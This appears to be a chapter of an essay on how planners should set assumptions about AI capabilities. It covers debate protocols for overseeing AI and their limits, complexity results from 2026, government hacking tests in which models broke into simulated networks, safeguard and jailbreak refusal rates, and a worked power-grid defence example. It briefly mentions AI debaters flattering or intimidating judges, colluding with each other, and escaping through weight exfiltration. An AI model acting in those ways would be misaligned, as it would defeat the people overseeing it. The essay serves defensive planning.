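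This is possible when the debate is about a procedure that the honest debater can carry out in full. If the procedure has a million steps, the honest debater can compare its own record with its opponent's, use about 20 halvings to find the first step where they differ, and ask the judge to check that one step. A more powerful opponent can't change what the correct step is. The main limitation is that somebody has to be able to write the procedure down. If an AI reaches a medical diagnosis by recognising a pattern that it can't break into checkable steps, the guarantee doesn't apply.

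Prover-estimator debate takes a different approach to arguments whose flaw nobody can find. The prover splits the question into smaller claims, and the estimator gives the probability that each one is true. Suppose Alice, the prover, offers 1,000 claims, and Bob, the estimator, knows that one is false but not which. He can rate each at 99.9%. If the claims were independent, the chance that all of them were true would be about 37%, so Bob can reject Alice's conclusion without finding the flaw. To beat him, Alice has to show that one of his estimates is wrong, but she doesn't know which claim is false either.

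But Bob can also cast a little doubt on every step of a sound argument. The guarantee therefore covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions still hold despite small errors in his estimates. It also requires the honest debater to have about as much computing power as its opponent. If Alice could tell which claim was false and Bob couldn't, she could exploit his equal ratings. Doubly-efficient debate needs nothing extra if we assume an unlimited opponent, but prover-estimator debate loses its guarantee.

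None of these theorems covers a judge whom the debaters can flatter or frighten, or two debaters who conspire, as Bob feared in *Extreme Security*. Developers have to test for those dangers with real people and models.

### When the worst case is misleading

Complexity theorists usually judge a method by the input on which it performs worst, and this can make a good method look useless. The standard example is the simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947 to find the best plan that meets a set of limits, for example, the cheapest diet that contains enough of every nutrient. The permitted plans form a many-sided shape, and the method moves from one corner of it to another, improving the plan each time.

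In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty designed a squashed cube on which a common version of the simplex method visits every corner. With 50 variables the cube has 2⁵⁰ corners, so a computer visiting a million a second would take about 36 years. Yet companies had been using the method successfully for decades, and on their problems it typically needed only a few times as many moves between corners as there were constraints.

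Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained the difference in 2001 with what they called smoothed analysis. An opponent chooses the worst possible input x, but then small random errors change every number in it. If T is the running time, σ is the typical size of the errors, and g is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, the smoothed running time is

max over x of the average of T(x + σg)

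Spielman and Teng proved that when random noise of size σ is added to any input, the expected running time of a version of the simplex method grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and with 1/σ. A small random change almost always makes a bad input easy. Prices and measurements in real problems contain small random errors, so a company planning its deliveries need not worry about bad inputs like the squashed cube. If it had insisted on a method with a good worst case, it would have given up one of the most useful algorithms of the century.

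This reassurance no longer holds when an opponent chooses the input, because the opponent can submit the exact squashed cube. In 2011 researchers showed that a small web request could keep a server busy for minutes if all its entries fell into the same slot of a lookup table. Ordinary requests would almost never do this.

Defenders can sometimes stop attackers from exploiting rare bad cases by adding randomness. After 2011 the maintainers of several programming languages made the slots depend on a secret random number, so attackers could no longer prepare a bad request. Quicksort, which *The Alignment Trap* used as an example of a method with a rare bad case, has a similar remedy. If the program chooses at random which items to compare the others with, sorting a million items takes about 28 million comparisons on average, whatever list the attacker submits. Without the random choices, the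 attacker could submit a list that takes up to 500 billion. As with the verifier's coin, the defence works however clever the attacker is, provided the attacker can't predict the random choices.

### Limits that are proved and limits that people believe in

Complexity theorists have given planners few proofs that a problem is too hard for any AI, and AI changed several of the theorists' beliefs in the autumn of 2026.

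| Question | What many researchers expected | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How does the work of multiplying two n-by-n matrices grow? | Like n² | Like n^(9/4), which is proved |
| How many steps does a Fourier transform of N numbers take? | About N log N | About N√(log N) in the standard model, which is proved |
| Does the hardest kind of logic puzzle always take fully exponential time? | Yes | No, which is proved |
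| Is the permanent of a matrix much harder to compute than the determinant? | Yes | Yes, which is proved |
| Is every problem with easily checked solutions also easy to solve? (P versus NP) | No | Open |

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the obvious way takes about n³ multiplications. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes how mathematicians reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.371 between 1969 and 2024. Since the answer has n² entries, the exponent can't be below 2, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. In October OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, which several mathematicians then reproduced in their own ways. In November it proved that no method can have a lower exponent. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes at least 2.8 million multiplications or divisions,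 not counting additions.

This limit applies to a superintelligence too. Anyone who had assumed that a sufficiently capable AI would find an n² method would have overestimated the AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he often heard colleagues express extreme confidence in the exponent 2, but was sceptical because he saw no strong argument for or against it.

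With the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, the mistake was in the other direction. The usual method dates from 1965 and takes about N log N steps. Researchers had proved that it was the best possible, but only under restrictions. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains that a 1973 proof assumed the calculation never multiplies by a number larger than one. OpenAI's method drops that restriction, though it won't change much in practice, since it could save at most a factor of four or five for a million samples. A proved limit therefore protects people only if its conditions hold for the AI they are worried about.

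The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, was a more important belief. It concerns 3-SAT, the puzzle of setting n switches on or off to satisfy a list of short conditions, and holds that every method takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, reports that OpenAI disproved the hypothesis in October. The new method's exponent is proportional to n log log n / √(log n), which falls below any fixed fraction of n once n is large enough.

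"Eventually" can mean only when n is very large. If the constant hidden in the formula is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent for a million switches is only about 3% smaller than n. But researchers had used the hypothesis to derive limits for many other problems, and all of those derivations lost their basis at once.

The 2026 proofs also confirmed some beliefs, including that the permanent of a matrix is hard to calculate. The permanent is a sum of products of the matrix's entries, like the determinant but without the minus signs. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly, but in November both Anthropic and OpenAI proved that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to calculate the permanent. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations needed for an n × n matrix grows at least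 as fast as 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c > 0.

That bound grows faster than any polynomial, but it guarantees little at practical sizes. With a constant of 1, it would require only about 3 million operations for a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, whereas the best known method takes around 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Nobody has proved that an AI couldn't do far better than that method. A planner who relies only on proved limits will usually rule out far less than people believe to be impossible.

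P versus NP is the most important open question about what computers can do. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. For example, a computer can easily check whether 300 Facebook users are all friends with one another, because they form only 44,850 pairs. But nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every possible one. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on 3 December that the question was still open.

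Most researchers think P and NP are different, but much of their evidence is that many people have tried and failed to find fast methods. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a note written two years earlier that lists this reason and adds that it isn't mathematical evidence. As with ciphers, an AI may succeed where people failed. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson says he lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the exponential time hypothesis fell, then raised it to 96% after the result on the permanent.

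Experts disagree more about when a proof will come. A day after giving those figures, Aaronson wrote that he felt one was close. Fortnow predicts that he won't see one in his lifetime, because a proof would have to rule out every possible efficient method and, he says, nobody has a good approach (Computational Complexity, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, 2026). A reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months. The reader added that people might once have said the same about ruling out every better way to stack spheres, which mathematicians eventually did. Results from 2026 support the reader's view, although OpenAI's big October release solved under 10% of the problems it had tried (Computational Complexity, *Open No More*, 2026).

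Even a proof settling whether P equals NP wouldn't show what AI can do in practice. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP even if the algorithms were too slow for anyone to use. The two could also differ while ordinary software solves nearly all the cases people care about. An AI planning a cyberattack needs to solve only the problem it faces, which may be easier than the hardest cases.

### Limits of information

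Some limits don't depend on how hard a calculation is, because the solver lacks the facts. A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about its present state grow exponentially. If an error starts at size e and doubles every d days, it reaches size E after

t = d × log₂(E / e) days

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely would then extend the forecast by only about 20 days, and a million times more precisely by about 40. Real forecasts would gain less, because errors in the smallest eddies grow fastest. Today's detailed forecasts become worse than historical averages after about ten days. An infinitely fast computer wouldn't extend that limit much, since it would still start from imperfect measurements, and quantum physics rules out perfect ones.

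Assuming maximal capability leaves out the limit that chaos puts on prediction, because an AI that knows everything knows the exact position of every molecule. But chaos restricts a superintelligence less than it might seem to. The AI could still predict averages, such as how many storms a region gets in a decade. It could also choose plans that don't depend on the unpredictable part, as a good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it. And because small nudges have large effects in a chaotic system, an AI that keeps measuring and correcting might control the system with very little force.

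If people cut off the AI's measurements, though, its errors start to grow again and it loses control. Chaos is therefore most useful to defenders who can also limit what the AI observes and how often it can act. Chaos offers less protection against manipulation. Some of what happens in a human brain may be chaotic, which would make a person's exact thoughts impossible to predict weeks ahead, but con artists can manipulate people without such predictions.

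## Setting a capability assumption and revising it

Few plans can rely on a proved limit or on keeping facts from an AI. For most decisions, planners have to estimate what AI will be able to do and change the estimate as evidence arrives. The practices of security engineers and cryptographers suggest a procedure:

1. Name the decision and how long it has to last.
2. State limits on the AI's computing power, number of copies, working time and access, but not on its cleverness.
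3. Rely on proved limits before limits that people only believe in.
4. Test current models with strong elicitation, a serious effort to draw out the most they can do.
5. Add a margin for progress over the life of the decision.
6. Attach further safeguards to triggers, such as a test result.
7. Set a date for reviewing the assumption.

A company that renews its security software every year needs to forecast AI only one year ahead. A power station lasts thirty years, and nobody can forecast AI that far ahead, so its owners should make the parts that depend on a forecast easy to replace.

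Like a cryptographer, the planner can assume the AI is arbitrarily clever within its stated resources, which can still be large. An attacker who runs 1,000 copies of a model day and night gets 168,000 hours of work a week, as much as 4,200 people working 40 hours each, though none of those copies can carry a disk out of a locked room.

The capacity of a cable is the most trustworthy limit on an AI, because no discovery in mathematics will change it. A well-studied cipher deserves somewhat less trust, and a hunch that AI will be bad at fooling engineers deserves very little. Plan A, the proposed agreement between the United States and China, follows this order fairly well. According to Astral Codex Ten, its data centres would have connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Researchers would also build deliberately misaligned models under tight control and check that they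 couldn't hack well enough to escape.

### What the tests of 2026 found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability on simulated company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) recounts that in April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimated it would take a person 20 hours. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10.

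AISI then built a much harder network, Zero Energy. Its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), states that the designers worked from a threat model and did not deliberately include a way in. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per attack. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, at a median of $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer.

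Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Switching off the safeguards makes sense for a planner worried about a stolen model, since a thief could remove them too. The lack of defenders and the setup error probably made the attack easier than a real one. Even so, planners can no longer count on attackers running short of money, because $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 attacks at the median price.

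The same test result can also mean different things to different planners. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 97% chance of getting in at least once. Someone who wants the model to do useful work will care more that it failed seven times. So testers assessing danger should allow long runs, good tools and many attempts. They should also count partial progress, because a pass mark alone gives little warning. OpenAI's models, for example, went from failing every attempt at Zero Energy to passing every completed one.

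METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

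Models look much weaker on work that requires judgement. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led an earlier round in October, averaging 65% on Epoch's marking scheme. It also gives reasons why benchmarks overstate what a model can do at work. Benchmark designers often pick tasks that are easy to grade and compare new models with older ones instead of with people, and developers sometimes train models for the test. METR saw a similar weakness when it asked models to design new evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows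 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of them useful.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Developers can train an AI by trial and error on tasks where a computer can check the result, and a break-in is easy to check because the intruder either gets in or doesn't. Checking whether a research question was worth asking takes much longer. Network defenders should therefore plan around results like AISI's, while anyone hoping to hand research over to AI should look at results like Epoch's. Both camps in the joint essay published by Asterisk had expected similar unevenness. They thought AI might match experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet none of them would have been very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

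### How precise the measurements are

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working hours, that a model completes half the time. It is becoming harder to use. A November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Extrapolating from the shorter tasks will overestimate how well models do on the longer ones.

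ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how the results would change if METR had misjudged how long people take to complete tasks. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Planners can therefore trust the measured trend more than the measured level, unless the people METR timed on hard tasks were unusually good, which would bias the trend too.

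Labels such as "hard" are even less reliable. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 30% of the challenges labelled medium and 39% of those labelled hard. It solved none in the top category, "Elite", which is evidence that today's models still have limits.

### How forecasters have done

Experts have recently underestimated AI progress. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February it had revised this to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded the revised trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected AI to speed up Anthropic's research substantially. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted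 a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

A year earlier, forecasters expected too much. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that progress on its quantitative metrics was about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the estimate to 75%. The scenario did slightly underestimate OpenAI's revenue. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had thought a time horizon of 8 hours by August 2025 was a serious possibility, but progress that year was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

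The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo had moved one of his median dates from late 2029 to mid-2028. That date was for an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI to write software. In August, they wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and they felt somewhat more confident.

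Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all think that in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, AI will probably surpass a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Their main reason was METR's report, which they take to mean that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%.

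When a measurement is that far from a model's forecast, the model, the measurement, or both may be wrong. METR's estimate comes from one company and has a wide range, so the new dates could easily move again. They are still a good reason not to plan on slow progress.

### What margin these errors justify

AISI's doubling time of 8 months was too long by a factor of 1.7. Greenblatt's low figure of 1.15 was also too low by a factor of about 1.7, if METR's central estimate is right. But progress in 2025 ran at about two thirds of the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. A planner who fears what AI might do could therefore assume twice the recent pace, which slightly more than covers both underestimates. A planner who needs AI to be good at something should assume no more than two thirds of the recent pace.

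If the length of hacking tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, as in AISI's trend, AI would complete tasks about 14 times as long as today's in 18 months. At twice that pace, it would make 36 months' worth of progress in the same period and complete tasks about 200 times as long, while at two thirds of the pace it would make 12 months' worth and complete tasks about 6 times as long. Misjudging today's level by a factor of 2.3 matters less, since AI would make up the difference in under six months at the trend's pace.

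The margin is large but finite, so planners can still compare defences. It could also be too small. METR's range reaches almost three times the earlier pace, and if AI keeps speeding up its own development, no fixed multiple will stay large enough for long. Planners can respond by reviewing the assumption more often. The AI Futures Project's forecasts went from stable to badly out of date in three months, so a yearly review is too slow for any decision that depends on the most advanced models.

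### Promises that depend on a test

AI companies have built much of their safety policy on if-then commitments, which are promises to apply a stated safeguard once the company finds or expects a stated capability. For example, a company might promise to encrypt and isolate a model's weights if the model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. The company avoids paying for the safeguard before it is needed, and people who disagree about when the capability will arrive can still agree on the promise.

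The weak point is late detection. Suppose a company tests its models every three months, takes a month to study the results and needs eight months to install the safeguard. A dangerous ability could then be in use for a year before the safeguard is ready. If ability doubles every d months and the whole delay is t months, the company should set its trigger at

2^(−t/d)

of the dangerous level. With a delay of 12 months and a doubling time of 4 months, that is one eighth. A trigger set at the dangerous level itself would go off a year too late.

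Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how hard it is to tell when a company has reached a capability threshold. Its policy sets a threshold for AI that doubles the pace at which AI improves. In February, Anthropic published a report on this risk that relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey was small and such surveys are known to be unreliable.

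In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but says they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

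On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its filing for a share sale that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the decision reflected its expectations of future models and its "overall rate of progress", not what it had seen current models do. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic had concluded that the model probably didn't meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the announcement was about where the research is heading rather than about a single model.

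If METR's suspicion about the July models is right, the announcement came almost four months late, long enough for METR's time horizon to double. The natural remedy is to act on expected capability, which gives a company time to prepare. But outsiders find it harder to check a forecast than a test result, and a company that wants to avoid a safeguard can lower its forecast. Independent auditors would therefore need to see the forecasts as well as the tests.

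### Safeguards switched on as a precaution

A company can also apply a safeguard when it can't rule a capability out. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It hadn't shown that the model could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule that out. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology for much the same reason.

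Anthropic had already measured the drawbacks of its main safeguard, classifiers, which are smaller models that screen what people ask and what the AI answers. In a test published early in 2025, they cut the share of 10,000 artificial attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also needed 23.7% more computing and raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. By January 2026 the company had a version that added about 1% to computing and wrongly refused about 0.05% of requests. For a service that handles ten million harmless requests a day, that is about 5,000 wrong refusals instead of 38,000.

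The precaution imposed little burden because it was narrow. Anthropic assumed that its model might have one specific ability and screened for questions about that ability. If it had assumed that the model had no limits, it couldn't have released the model.

OpenAI took a similar step with hacking in 2026. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking ability. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and security in response. The precaution looks right, because AISI's results later supported the "Critical" rating.

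The new safeguards are better but far from complete. In OpenAI's own test of attempts to trick its models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt were independent, someone who made 20 of them would still have an 83% chance of succeeding with Astra at least once. OpenAI also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky. This probably blocks more legitimate requests than screening for weapons questions does, because people who defend networks ask many of the same things as people who attack them.

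### A power company's choice

Suppose a company that runs a regional power grid has $10 million for new defences, which have to last for 18 months, until June 2028. It plans for an attacker with $1 million of computing, 1,000 copies of a model and one stolen staff login, but with no accomplice inside a substation. It considers three levels of AI:

- Level 1 can break into office networks that nobody is watching, as GPT-6.2 Astra already can without its safeguards.
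- Level 2 can also get past a security team and often reaches the systems that control the grid.
- Level 3 can defeat any software defence that the company could buy.

The company thinks an attacker will probably have level 1 or 2 by June 2028. If AI advances at twice the recent pace, level 3 is possible, and the company gives it a 10% chance.

One option is to spend the whole $10 million on separation, rebuilding the control systems so that nothing connects them to the office or the internet. This would leave the office systems, including billing and customer records, as vulnerable as before. Under the other option, the company would spend $4 million on monitoring and repairing its software, $3 million on one-way links that let readings out of major substations but no commands in, and $2.5 million on spare parts and practice in running the grid by hand. The last $0.5 million would pay for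 detailed plans for separation, in case it becomes necessary.

The table shows what each option would save. The losses already allow for the chance that nobody attacks.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 45% | 45% | 10% | |
| Expected loss with no new defences | $20 million | $80 million | $300 million | $75 million |
| Saved by separation | $4 million | $40 million | $180 million | $37.8 million |
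| Saved by the mixture | $16 million | $56 million | $90 million | $41.4 million |

The mixture is slightly better. If levels 1 and 2 stay equally likely, separation becomes the better choice once the chance of level 3 exceeds 13.5%, by the same break-even reasoning as for the government's computers. A company that planned only for level 3 would choose separation and save $3.6 million less on average than with the mixture. A company that assumed an AI with no limits couldn't choose between them, because neither would stop such an AI.

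The two options are close enough that new evidence could reverse the choice. The company might decide now to build the separation if a public test shows a model getting through a monitored network and then taking over a control system in the same attack. It should ask its regulator in advance to approve the spending, on the condition that it begins only after such a result.

The plans are worth having because they reduce the delay. Suppose they cut the building time from 12 months to 6. If the company checks the evidence every three months, the longest delay falls from 15 months to 9. For a doubling time of 4.7 months, the company can then set the trigger at about a quarter of the dangerous level instead of a ninth. This lets it wait for stronger evidence, so it is less likely to rebuild its control systems unnecessarily.

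All the figures are invented, and a real company would find the probabilities hardest to estimate. It could first find the break-even probability, which is 13.5% here, and then ask security engineers only whether they think the chance of level 3 is above or below it. It should ask again every three months, and immediately after a result as surprising as Zero Energy.

### Signs of a bad assumption

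An assumption is probably bad if no evidence could change it. Planners can test theirs by writing down beforehand which results would make them raise or lower it. People who assume AI will be weak need this test as much as anyone. If they dismiss the Zero Energy result because nobody was defending the network, they should say now what they will conclude if a model succeeds against a defended one. Someone who assumes an AI with no limits should say what a model would have to fail at, and how often, before they would lower their estimate.

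It is also a bad sign if the assumption rules out every defence the planner can afford. The power company learns nothing useful from an adviser who tells it that only a billion-dollar rebuild would be safe. But the adviser may be right, and in that case the company should take the evidence to the government, which can pay for more or restrict the AI, and still spend its own $10 million on whatever works best against weaker attackers.

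Planners should also distrust an estimate that changes with the audience. A company may tell investors that its AI will soon do the work of a research department, then budget for security as if the same AI will barely manage an intern's job. A cautious company would do the reverse, estimating the AI's dangers high and its usefulness low.
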